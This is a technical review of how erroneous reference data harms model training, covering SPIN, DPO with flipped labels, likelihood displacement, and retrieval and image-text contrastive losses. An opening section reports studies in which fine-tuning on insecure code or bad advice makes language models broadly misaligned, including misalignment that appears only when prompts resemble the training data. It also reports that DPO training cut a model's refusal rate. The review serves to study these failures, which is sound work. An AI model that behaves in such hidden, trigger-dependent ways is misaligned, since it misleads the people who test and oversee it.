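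Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits how the loss works. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Making such a character more active raises the probability of all the bad answers at once, which lowers the loss across the whole dataset. The character then shows up in other conversations. The researchers found that strengthening an internal feature associated with toxic characters made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and that weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

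Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000 to find out how much wrong data causes misbehaviour. Mild misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. The toxic-character feature became more active with as little as 5% wrong data, a level at which the behavioural tests detected no misbehaviour.

The effect of wrong answers depends on the correct answers mixed with them as well as on how many wrong ones there are. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, about 300 wrong health answers among 5,700 correct ones caused no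 visible misbehaviour. The models, subjects and graders differed, but the contrast suggests that correct examples counteract wrong ones.

It also matters which wrong examples are used. With the 5% that Paulo and colleagues estimated to be most influential, the rate of misaligned answers was up to 60%, compared with about 20% for the least influential. No single safe share of wrong data is therefore likely to hold across datasets. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) looked for such a threshold with GPT-4o, but its findings are reported inconsistently. The abstract says that 10–25% wrong data badly reduced performance, while the results section calls the effect insignificant.

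Standard tests can also miss the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Some misbehaviour remained when insecure code made up 5% of the data. In another test, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other dishes misbehaved only when the question mentioned fishing or the sea.

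The main doubt is whether honest mistakes in curated references have the same effect. The bad advice in these experiments came from a model instructed to answer wrongly, whereas an answer that follows a withdrawn guideline reads like the work of a careful doctor. A model trained on such answers should therefore be less likely to imitate a malicious speaker. Betley and colleagues found no broad misbehaviour when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which suggests that the apparent motive matters. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data did misbehave, but only when test prompts resembled the training prompts.

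Further training on good data appears to repair the damage quickly, but it can leave some of it in place. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misbehaviour on their test questions with 35 small training steps on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained for much longer, on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and their models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code.

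## What contrastive training does with wrong references

In the running example, a model trained to imitate the outdated answer, drug A, has no training examples that contain the correct answer, drug B. In contrastive training, drug B can appear as the response to avoid. Training then lowers drug B's probability directly, as well as by raising drug A's.

### Self-play against the reference

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which always prefers the human reference to the model's own answer, works in rounds. At the start of a round, the current model writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$ in the fine-tuning set, and training compares that answer with the reference $y$. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* gives the loss for one pair as

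$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model being trained and $p_t$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the round. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the reference and away from its own answer, scaled by the positive number $\lambda$. The loss falls as the margin grows. After the round, the trained model generates new answers for the next one.

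The formula does not depend on which answer is true. One prompt in the paper is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel, and the reference answer is buses. The model first answered that 55% of them drive, a figure it may have made up, according to the paper. After a round of training, its answer was public transport. Training would have changed the answer in the same way even if most commuters really did drive.

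The assumption that the reference is better can still hold often enough to be useful. In the paper's tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, four rounds of contrastive training raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while another pass of likelihood training on data from the same source lowered it to 57.2. The gains from contrastive training shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 0.2 in the last. An OpenAI model had written the dialogues that served as human answers.

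The paper's Theorem 5.2 describes where this process ends, assuming the model can reproduce the distribution of the references exactly. Once it does, no further change can lower the loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Until then, training can still lower the loss for some $\lambda$. Likelihood training has the same end point, so if a tenth of the references on some kind of question recommend drug A, a fully trained model will recommend A a tenth of the time under either method. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests letting the target change during training as a way past it.

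### The first step matches likelihood training

SPIN and likelihood training also begin in the same direction. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla L = -\lambda\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \ln p_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla \ln p_\theta(y'\mid x)\right]$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. At the first step of a round, the model in training is identical to the starting model, so the margin is 0 and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. The rejected answer is a random sample from that same model. Averaged over all the answers it might have written, the last term vanishes, because probabilities always add up to one:

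$$\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla \sum_{y'} p_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

What remains is $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla \ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the likelihood gradient multiplied by $\lambda/2$.

The drug example gives the same result by hand. The model starts with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, and A is the reference. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by equal amounts:

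| Model's own answer | How often | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | 60% | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C (wrong) | 30% | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A (same as the reference) | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The SPIN update is these averages multiplied by $\lambda/2$. Without that factor, the averages equal the pushes that likelihood training gave the same three answers. Explicitly rejecting B therefore adds nothing at first, because likelihood training already lowers each wrong-looking answer in proportion to its probability. The factor $\lambda/2$ makes little practical difference because the paper's training used RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

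The match holds only on average. SPIN draws one answer per prompt, so its individual steps are noisier, and the noise may not average out when there are few similar prompts.

### Where the two methods part

The rejected answers stay fixed for the whole round as the model changes, so B remains the rejected answer in 60% of the pairs however rarely the model would now give it. The strength of the push against B depends on the margin, whereas in likelihood training it equals B's current probability and so weakens as B becomes less likely.

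Suppose training on the wrong reference has brought the model to 0.98 for A and 0.01 each for B and C. The push on B, compared with its strength at the first step, is then:

| Method | Remaining push on B |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 1.7% |
| SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.3% |
| SPIN with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 69% |

With a small $\lambda$, B's odds against A must fall enormously before the margin is large enough to weaken the push against B. The SPIN paper set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in every round but the last, when it used 5.0. At 0.1, training keeps suppressing B, the correct answer, even after it has almost disappeared. Drawing fresh answers for the next round should reduce this suppression, since few of them will name B. But from the second round on, the paper also reused the previous round's answers, and the margin for those pairs starts again from zero.

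A small $\lambda$ can also make a model more wrong than its references. According to the paper's Theorem 5.4, if a round of training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and the model is flexible enough, the new model satisfies

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the references. Take a kind of question for which 10% of the references give a particular wrong answer, while the model gives it only 5% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the old model cancels out of the formula and the new one is wrong 10% of the time, as often as the references. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ratio in brackets is squared. The wrong answer gets a weight of $0.05 \times 2^2 = 0.20$ and the right answer gets $0.95 \times (0.90/0.95)^2 \approx 0.85$, so the new model is wrong 19% of the time. The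 next round would take it back to 5%, and the one after that to 19% again.

In effect, a small $\lambda$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes the references from the model's answers. If the references are better written but also contain more of some error, the model learns to overdo both. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives the wrong answer a 99% probability. Real training stops far short of that. The paper used two passes per round at a low learning rate and found that further passes within a round neither helped much nor did harm, at least on its benchmarks, most of which were unrelated to errors in the references.

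Later work found SPIN less stable than the original paper did. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw SPIN's average score peak at the third round and then decline. They attribute this to SPIN's loss, which depends on the gap between the scores of the reference and the model's answer. When the two are identical, the gap is zero whatever the model does, so the pair provides no training signal. Their method instead scores each answer separately, like a classifier deciding whether it came from the dataset. They prove that this method converges stably to the distribution of the references, which is an improvement only where the references are right.

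*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a third answer, which the model wrote before any self-play, and ranks it last. This keeps the loss informative after the model's current answers have come to match the references. If a reference is wrong, however, the third answer could also push the model in the wrong direction. As the model moves towards drug A, its current answers name A more often than its original ones did, and ranking the original answers last rewards that change.

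### When both answers lose probability

The same team noticed that, under SPIN, the references had higher rewards but lower probabilities than the model's own answers. This can happen because the reward margin counts only changes since the start of the round. If the probability of A, the wrong reference, rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while that of B, the correct answer, falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the margin moves in favor of A, but the model is still more than twice as likely to give B.

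The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. If the probability of the chosen response, A, drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and that of the rejected response, B, drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the loss goes down because A has become more likely relative to B. C now has the remaining probability of 0.85.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They gave models a statement and trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer one word over another when replying whether they agreed. The table gives the chosen word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs:

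| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

In the first row, the probability moved to another spelling of the same word, which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it moved to words with a different or opposite meaning.

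This happens because a model computes each word's score by multiplying its internal state by a list of numbers belonging to that word, so changing the state moves every score at once. As a simplified example, suppose each word has just one number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of their difference, $-1 - (-2) = +1$. A step of size 1 then changes the scores by −2, −1 and +2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes" would become about 0.45, 0.02 and 0.53.

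Displacement is therefore worst when the chosen and rejected responses have similar internal representations. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but displacement lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses largely prevented this, and worked better than adding a likelihood term for the chosen response.

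None of these experiments used wrong references, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which response is right. An outdated reference might read "The first-choice treatment is drug A" and the rejected response "The first-choice treatment is drug B". Overlap in wording is a poor predictor of displacement, according to Razin and colleagues, so this pair may or may not be affected. If it is, training could make both answers less likely and a third, drug C, more likely. A developer who then checked for the outdated advice would find drug A recommended less often than before and might conclude that the wrong reference had done no harm.

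Pushing down a response that is already unlikely has another side effect, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the squeezing effect. Training that only lowers one answer's probability raises the score of every other answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. If the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.29, 0.01 and 0.70, one step of size 1 that pushes down only B lowers B to 0.002 and A to 0.22, and raises C to 0.78. Most of C's gain comes from A, which the update did not target, because B had only 0.01 to lose.

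Raising the probability of the chosen word offsets this effect when both answers are one word long, but not when the replies are longer. Once two longer replies diverge, the rejected reply's later words appear in a context that the chosen reply never reaches. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, call the result "rich-get-richer" because probability collects on whatever was already most likely under the model. When the rejected reply is the correct one, this can make the model more confident in a third answer as easily as in the reference.

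### Preference pairs that point the wrong way

DPO uses the same loss as SPIN, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, but its preference pairs are fixed in advance and it keeps the same starting model throughout. In DPO, a reversed pair comes from a mistake in labelling which answer is better. SPIN always prefers the reference to the model's own answer, so the pair is reversed whenever the reference is wrong and the model's answer is correct.

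The weight on each pair's gradient is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is again the margin. The weight is about 0.95 when the margin is −3, 0.5 when it is 0 and 0.05 when it is +3. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs whose label the model has moved against. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that this weighting helps when the labels are right but makes DPO sensitive to reversed pairs.

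Reversed pairs gain extra weight only as training proceeds. Every margin is zero at the start, so a reversed pair initially has the same weight as any other, even if the model gives the rejected response a much higher probability. (In likelihood training, an improbable reference gets the strongest push from the first step.) Suppose 10 of 100 pairs are reversed at random, and the model learns the general pattern from the other 90. If those 90 reach a margin of +3 while the reversed pairs fall to −3, the total weight is $90 \times 0.047 \approx 4.3$ for the sound pairs and $10 \times 0.953 \approx 9.5$ for the reversed ones, so a tenth of the data accounts for 69% of the weight.

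A systematic error creates no such conflict. If every pair about a drug has the outdated advice as its preferred answer, no correct pairs on that topic offset the error. The margins all grow, the weights shrink, and the loss falls as it would on correct data.

The end point for random flips follows from the same weights. Among pairs so alike that the model gives them all the same margin, a share $r$ is reversed. The pushes balance when

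$$(1-r)\,\sigma(-m) = r\,\sigma(m), \quad \text{that is,} \quad m = \ln\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Dividing the margin by $\beta$ shows how far training would shift the odds of the better response against the worse one:

| Share of similar pairs reversed | Margin in favor of the better response | Change in its odds, $\beta = 0.5$ | Change in its odds, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.2 | 81 times higher | 3.5 billion times higher |
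| 40% | +0.4 | 2.3 times higher | 58 times higher |
| 50% | 0 | none | none |
| 60% | −0.4 | 2.3 times lower | 58 times lower |

Real training rarely runs long enough to reach these values. But the table shows why DPO can tolerate many random flips if the right label stays in the majority for each kind of pair, and why it cannot correct for a wrong majority.

### Experiments with reversed pairs

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made the first systematic measurements of how wrong preference labels affect training, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Their model had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They cite estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. To control the error rate, they had a larger scoring model label pairs of summaries and chat replies, treated its labels as correct, and then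 flipped some of them. They measured how often the scoring model preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's.

The damage accelerated as the flip rate rose. Flipping another ten percentage points of the pairs lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the pairs reversed, but with purely random labels it left the model worse than before. Raising $\beta$, which ties the model more tightly to the starting model, did not protect it and sometimes hurt.

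Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise and concluded that the rate matters, not the type. One kind flipped every pair with equal probability, another flipped close calls more often, and the last added random errors to the responses' scores. Under all three, the better response in any given pair was still more likely to win as long as the rate was below 50%. Their conclusion therefore does not cover systematic errors, such as those from a guideline that gets every pair on one topic wrong.

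A theorem by Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, has the same boundary. It covers DPO and several related losses, and it guarantees that the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays below

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, $d$ is the size of the model's internal representation and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the inputs cluster. The flip rate does not appear in the bound at all. It only has to stay below one half by a distance that shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

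The result depends heavily on its conditions. The flips must be independent of the input, the training must be short, and the inputs must fall into two well-separated clusters, one for each correct answer. With $d = 4096$, as in Llama, the exponential is practically zero when $\gamma$ is 1, but it is 0.37 when $\gamma$ is 0.05, which is too large to guarantee much. For loosely clustered data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, so going from 10% to 40% flips requires at least 16 times as many pairs.

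Im and Li tested the prediction on Llama models, which had to agree or disagree with statements expressing a certain trait. Statements about willingness to make acausal trades formed well-separated groups inside the model, and accuracy on them stayed stable until flip rates were high. Statements about a desire to remove safety precautions were less separated, and accuracy fell at lower flip rates. The smallest model had the weakest separation and was the least robust, so a flip rate that is harmless for one model can damage another.

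Im and Li expect their result to extend to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, using the average rate. That would help little with systematic errors. If 5% of the pairs are reversed and all the reversed pairs are about one drug, the model could have a low average error and still be wrong about that drug every time.

Experiments with systematic flips are rare. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed pairs according to length, so that the data favored shorter responses. Its method outperformed other noise-resistant methods on both these flips and random ones. However, a developer can easily notice a length bias by counting words, which wouldn't reveal a bias toward outdated medical advice.

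Other results conflict about how fragile plain DPO is. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports a marked decline as random flips rise from 0% to 40%. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, found almost none. They trained Zephyr-7B on preferences from GPT-4 Turbo or from people and scored it on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following marked out of 10:

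| Pairs reversed | GPT-4 Turbo's preferences | People's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 |

Before DPO, the model scored 6.75. This table more likely shows that the test did not register what the labels taught than that DPO tolerates wrong labels. With half the pairs reversed at random, the data carry no information about which response is better. Yet the score was slightly higher than with clean labels for GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, and only 0.02 points lower for people's. The direction of the preferences therefore did not produce the small gain from GPT-4 Turbo's pairs. A general benchmark can fail to detect wrong labels even when most pairs are reversed.

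### Few tests compare the methods directly

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether likelihood training or contrastive training does more damage when both use the same wrong references. The experiments above compare flip rates within one kind of loss, or compare contrastive losses with one another. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), for example, finds substantial differences in robustness among preference losses. Devanathan and colleagues include a model trained by likelihood, but only as the starting point for DPO.

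The nearest thing to a comparison comes from robotics. *RoDiF* (2026) trained robot controllers on human feedback, some of it deliberately corrupted, and measured how often they completed their task:

| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (contrastive only) | 43% | 10% | 27% |
| IPO (contrastive only) | 65% | 49% | 69% |
| CPO (contrastive plus likelihood) | 76% | 77% | 78% |

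The method with a likelihood term was the steadiest, but it was also harder to steer. Its controllers adopted the behavior the feedback was meant to teach only about 70% of the time, with or without corruption, and a method that responds weakly to feedback will also be less affected by errors in it. The other two methods did better at 30% corruption than at 20%, which suggests that the results varied considerably by chance. None of the three methods was pure likelihood training, and robot movements differ greatly from written answers.

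A likelihood term should have mixed effects on wrong references. It discourages displacement, so the chosen response is less likely to lose probability. But when the chosen response names the outdated drug, this also makes the model learn the error more reliably.

A proper test would train one copy of a model to imitate references with known errors and another copy to prefer those references to its own answers. If the derivation above is right, the two copies should start out alike and diverge during the round, and the correct answer should recover less easily in the second copy.

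### When the human answer is the rejected one

A contrastive method does not have to assume that the human answer is best. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, translate 2,009 sentences per language pair from FLORES-200, a multilingual dataset with human-written references. Two automatic metrics then scored the two machine translations and the human reference against the source sentence alone. The highest-scoring version became the chosen response and the lowest became the rejected one, so the human reference could be either.

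One metric rated ALMA's translation above the human reference for 73% of sentences translated into English, and the other did so for 60%. For sentences translated out of English, the shares were 42% and 35%.

Training used CPO, the same method as in the robot experiment. CPO combines a DPO-like term that doesn't use a starting model with a likelihood term for the chosen translation. By these metrics, the trained model matched or exceeded GPT-4 and the winners of annual translation competitions.

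The losing references were not necessarily worse. Xu and colleagues give the example "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which they fault for leaving the abbreviation unexplained. GPT-4 translated the Chinese sentence as saying that Martelly had been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council for the fifth time. But FLORES-200's makers had English text translated into the other languages, so the English reference is the original. Martelly was Haiti's president, and this was the fifth such council under his presidency. The Chinese translator misunderstood the English, and GPT-4 accurately translated the mistaken Chinese.

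A metric that is given only the Chinese sentence and its translation cannot detect this. GPT-4's version is a better translation of the Chinese, but what it says about Haiti is false. The dataset's history may also help explain why the models beat the references mainly when translating into English. In that direction, the reference is the original text, and the source sentence is a translation that had already strayed from it.

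Letting an outside judge pick the winner replaces errors in the references with errors in the judge. For the drug question, a judge with access to current guidelines would put B first and correct the wrong reference. A judge that had learned from the withdrawn guideline would put A first and make the same error on every question on the topic. An evaluation that relied on the same judge might not reveal the error. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues averaged three metrics, two of which they had also used to pick the training pairs.

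## Wrong pairings in search and image-text models

Search engines and image-text models often rely on contrastive training, which represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers giving its position in a space. In search, training moves a question's vector towards the vector of a passage that somebody marked as answering it, and away from the vectors of other passages. The pairing is the reference data, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false match joins a question to a passage that doesn't answer it. A false non-match treats a passage that answers the question as one that doesn't, usually because nobody marked it.

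### Pulling and pushing

The usual loss is called InfoNCE. If a question has similarity $s_+$ to its marked match and $s_k$ to non-match $k$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability $P_+$ that the model gives to the match, and each non-match has a probability $P_k$ of the same form. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that training pulls on the match with strength $(1-P_+)/\tau$ and pushes on each non-match with strength $P_k/\tau$, so the non-match most similar to the question gets the hardest push. These are the same forces as in likelihood training, with other passages in place of other answers.

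A question in HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, asks when the world's premier professional ice hockey league was established. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, found that one passage marked as a match was about the Minnesota Wild, a team established in 1997. A passage with the right answer, that the National Hockey League was founded in 1917, was among the non-matches. The table uses invented similarities, two invented passages and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1. The actual forces are 10 times the values in the last column.

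| Passage | Label | Similarity | Probability | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Wild, 1997 | Match (false) | 0.6 | 0.114 | Pull of 0.886 |
| National Hockey League, 1917 | Non-match (false) | 0.8 | 0.844 | Push of 0.844 |
| Rules of ice hockey | Non-match | 0.5 | 0.042 | Push of 0.042 |
| Bread recipe | Non-match | 0.0 | 0.0003 | Push of 0.0003 |

The model already ranks the right passage first, and 95% of the push goes into undoing that ranking. If the first two labels were swapped, the pull on the 1917 passage would be only 0.156. The false non-match would do the same harm even if the passage marked as the match were a good one, because the push depends on the similarities and not on which passages answer the question.

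A higher temperature spreads the push more evenly. At $\tau = 1$, the 1917 passage would get 46% of it. But Wang and Liu found that the loss works well only if it concentrates somewhat on similar items, so a developer can't remove the problem just by raising the temperature.

### Relevant passages that nobody marked

MS MARCO, a collection of questions typed into the Bing search engine, has 8.8 million passages but only about 1.1 marked matches per question. Annotators saw only a few passages for each question, and training treats the rest as non-matches.

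Unmarked relevant passages cause little trouble when developers pick the non-matches at random. If each question had ten of them, a random sample of 4,095 passages would include one for about one question in 200. But random passages are mostly too easy to teach the model much, so developers also search for passages that resemble the question and use the unmarked ones as "hard negatives". That search is designed to find relevant passages, so it also finds the ones the annotators missed.

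In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked by hand the top passages not marked as correct for 100 MS MARCO questions, and judged about 70% of them to be correct or highly relevant. For a question about the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top unmarked passage named the Thompson test, as the marked passage did. The team then trained retrievers, models that find passages, with different non-matches and scored them by mean reciprocal rank. This measure gives a question 100 points if the first correct passage comes first, 50 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place.

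| Non-matches used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Marked matches of other questions | 33.3 |
| Hard negatives, unfiltered | 26.0 |
| Hard negatives, after filtering | 36.4 |

The filter was a slower model that reads the question and passage together. Qu and colleagues kept only the passages that it confidently rejected.

The effect of unfiltered hard negatives varies, so the seven-point loss is not a general measure of their harm. *Condenser* (2021) reports that unfiltered hard negatives improved both its own retriever and an ordinary one, and suggests that its search had found better negatives. The scores also depend on the dataset's sparse labels, so a retriever can lose points for ranking a correct but unmarked passage first.

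Thakur and colleagues checked hard negatives on a much larger scale, in six datasets with about 676,000 training questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to look for false non-matches and the more capable GPT-4o to recheck the questions it flagged. The share of questions with at least one false non-match ranged from about 3% in SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers, to more than half in MS MARCO. (The paper's text gives 56% for MS MARCO, but the counts in its table give 67%.) The share of wrong labels is much lower, because an MS MARCO question has 25 hard negatives on average and most affected questions had only one or two false ones.

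The team trained two retrievers on the original data and on repaired versions of it. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results. Seven of the 16 test sets came from collections the retrievers had not trained on.

| Treatment of false non-matches | E5, all 16 | E5, the 7 new sets | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, the 7 new sets |
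|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Whole question removed | 0.506 | 0.423 | – | – |
| Only the false non-matches removed | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabelled as matches | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Removing the false non-matches stops training from pushing true matches apart, but this step alone gave less than half of E5's gain and slightly lowered Qwen's scores. Most of the benefit seems to come from the extra matches, so in these data the loss of good examples did more harm than their use as non-matches. The gains are also small, and dropping eight of the original fifteen datasets had already raised E5's score by 0.010 on 14 test sets.

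The relabelling also introduces errors. GPT-4o and people both judged 670 of the pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.39. In one case, GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine* for a question asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, got a larger gain with an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the question, then ranks these extracts. If a hard negative ranks above the marked match, the team relabels it as a match. They drop any other hard negative that contains part of an answer. This raised E5's average from 0.508 to 0.521. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the average fell to 0.501, lower than with the unrepaired data. The smaller model relabelled 3.1 of up to ten hard negatives per question, compared with 1.6 for the larger one, and probably promoted many passages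 that didn't answer the question.

Neither method corrects a false match. Thakur and colleagues found the hockey error themselves but left the marked matches unchanged because a human had chosen them. Choi and colleagues instruct the model to rank any extract that contradicts the marked match below it. If the model followed these instructions on the hockey question, it would rank the extract giving 1917 below the one giving 1997. The right passage would drop out of the non-matches, so training would no longer push the question away from it, but would still pull the question towards the wrong passage.

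### Captions that don't fit the picture

Image-text models use the same loss, with pictures and captions in place of questions and passages. CLIP, the best-known of them, learned from about 400 million pictures and the text that appeared with them on the web. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes raw web pairs as often extremely noisy, with spam, stock phrases and text unrelated to the picture. Developers therefore filter them. The makers of LAION-400M, a public substitute for CLIP's unreleased data, used CLIP as the filter, so a wrong caption could stay in if CLIP scored it as a good match for the picture.

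Filtering doesn't remove every mismatch. *ReCon* (2025) puts the share of mismatched or weakly matched pairs in Conceptual Captions, another web collection, at 3% to 20%. The range is wide, perhaps partly because a caption can fit a picture loosely without being wrong.

False non-matches are the bigger problem in datasets with carefully written captions. MS-COCO has five captions for each photograph, and training treats every other caption as a non-match, though a caption about a man playing tennis may fit dozens of photographs. *ECCV Caption* (2022) used models and people to recheck part of the dataset. It found 3.6 times as many correct captions for the images as the original labels, and 8.5 times as many correct images for the captions.

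Researchers often measure the harm from false matches by mismatching some pairs on purpose. They score a model by adding six percentages, which show how often the right partner appears in the top one, five or ten results when searching from image to text and from text to image. A perfect model scores 600. *Learning to Rematch Mismatched Pairs for Robust Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports one such test on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, in which IMRAM, an ordinary model, scored 432 and NCR, a method designed for mismatched pairs, scored 491. On MS-COCO, IMRAM scored 491 and NCR scored 515.

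The gain was smaller on NoW, a dataset whose mismatches arose naturally. There, *PC$^2$* (2024) reports 131 for an ordinary model, 137 for NCR and 151 for its own method. The two papers use different ordinary models, so the gains are not strictly comparable. But natural mismatches are probably harder to detect, because a bad web caption may be partly right, while a caption taken from another picture usually describes a different scene.

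### Pairs made from class labels

Contrastive training can protect an image classifier from wrong labels or make it more vulnerable to them, depending on whether the labels decide which images count as a match. This is why research on image classification seems to disagree about its effect.

SimCLR, a widely used training method, needs no labels. It crops and recolours each image in two ways and treats the two versions as a match. In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) pretrained a network with SimCLR and then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on faulty labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced 90% of its labels with random ones. About 81% of the labels were then wrong, because some of the random ones happened to be correct. The pretrained network reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 42.7%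 for one trained from scratch.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit because the second figure comes from a different paper, which used a smaller network. A fairer comparison uses Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs with about 38% wrong labels. Accuracy on it rose from 68.9% to 73.3% when SimCLR replaced the usual pretraining on labelled photographs of other things.

SimCLR creates its own false non-matches. In a batch of 1,024 images from ten equally common classes, each image has about 100 others of its own class, and training pushes it away from all of them. Wang and Liu warn that this can break up natural groups, especially at low temperatures. Ghosh and Lan's results suggest that a model can learn useful groups despite many such errors.

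Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) instead treats any two images with the same label as a match, so a pair can be false if either label is wrong. Suppose there are $C$ equally common classes and a share $\gamma$ of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. Two images with the same label then truly belong together with probability

$$(1-\gamma)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{C-1}$$

The first term covers pairs with two correct labels, and the second covers pairs from one class that received the same wrong label. The table sets the resulting share of false matches beside accuracies on CIFAR-10 from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*:

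| Wrong labels | False matches | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 36% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| 40% | 62% | 78.9% | 80.5% |
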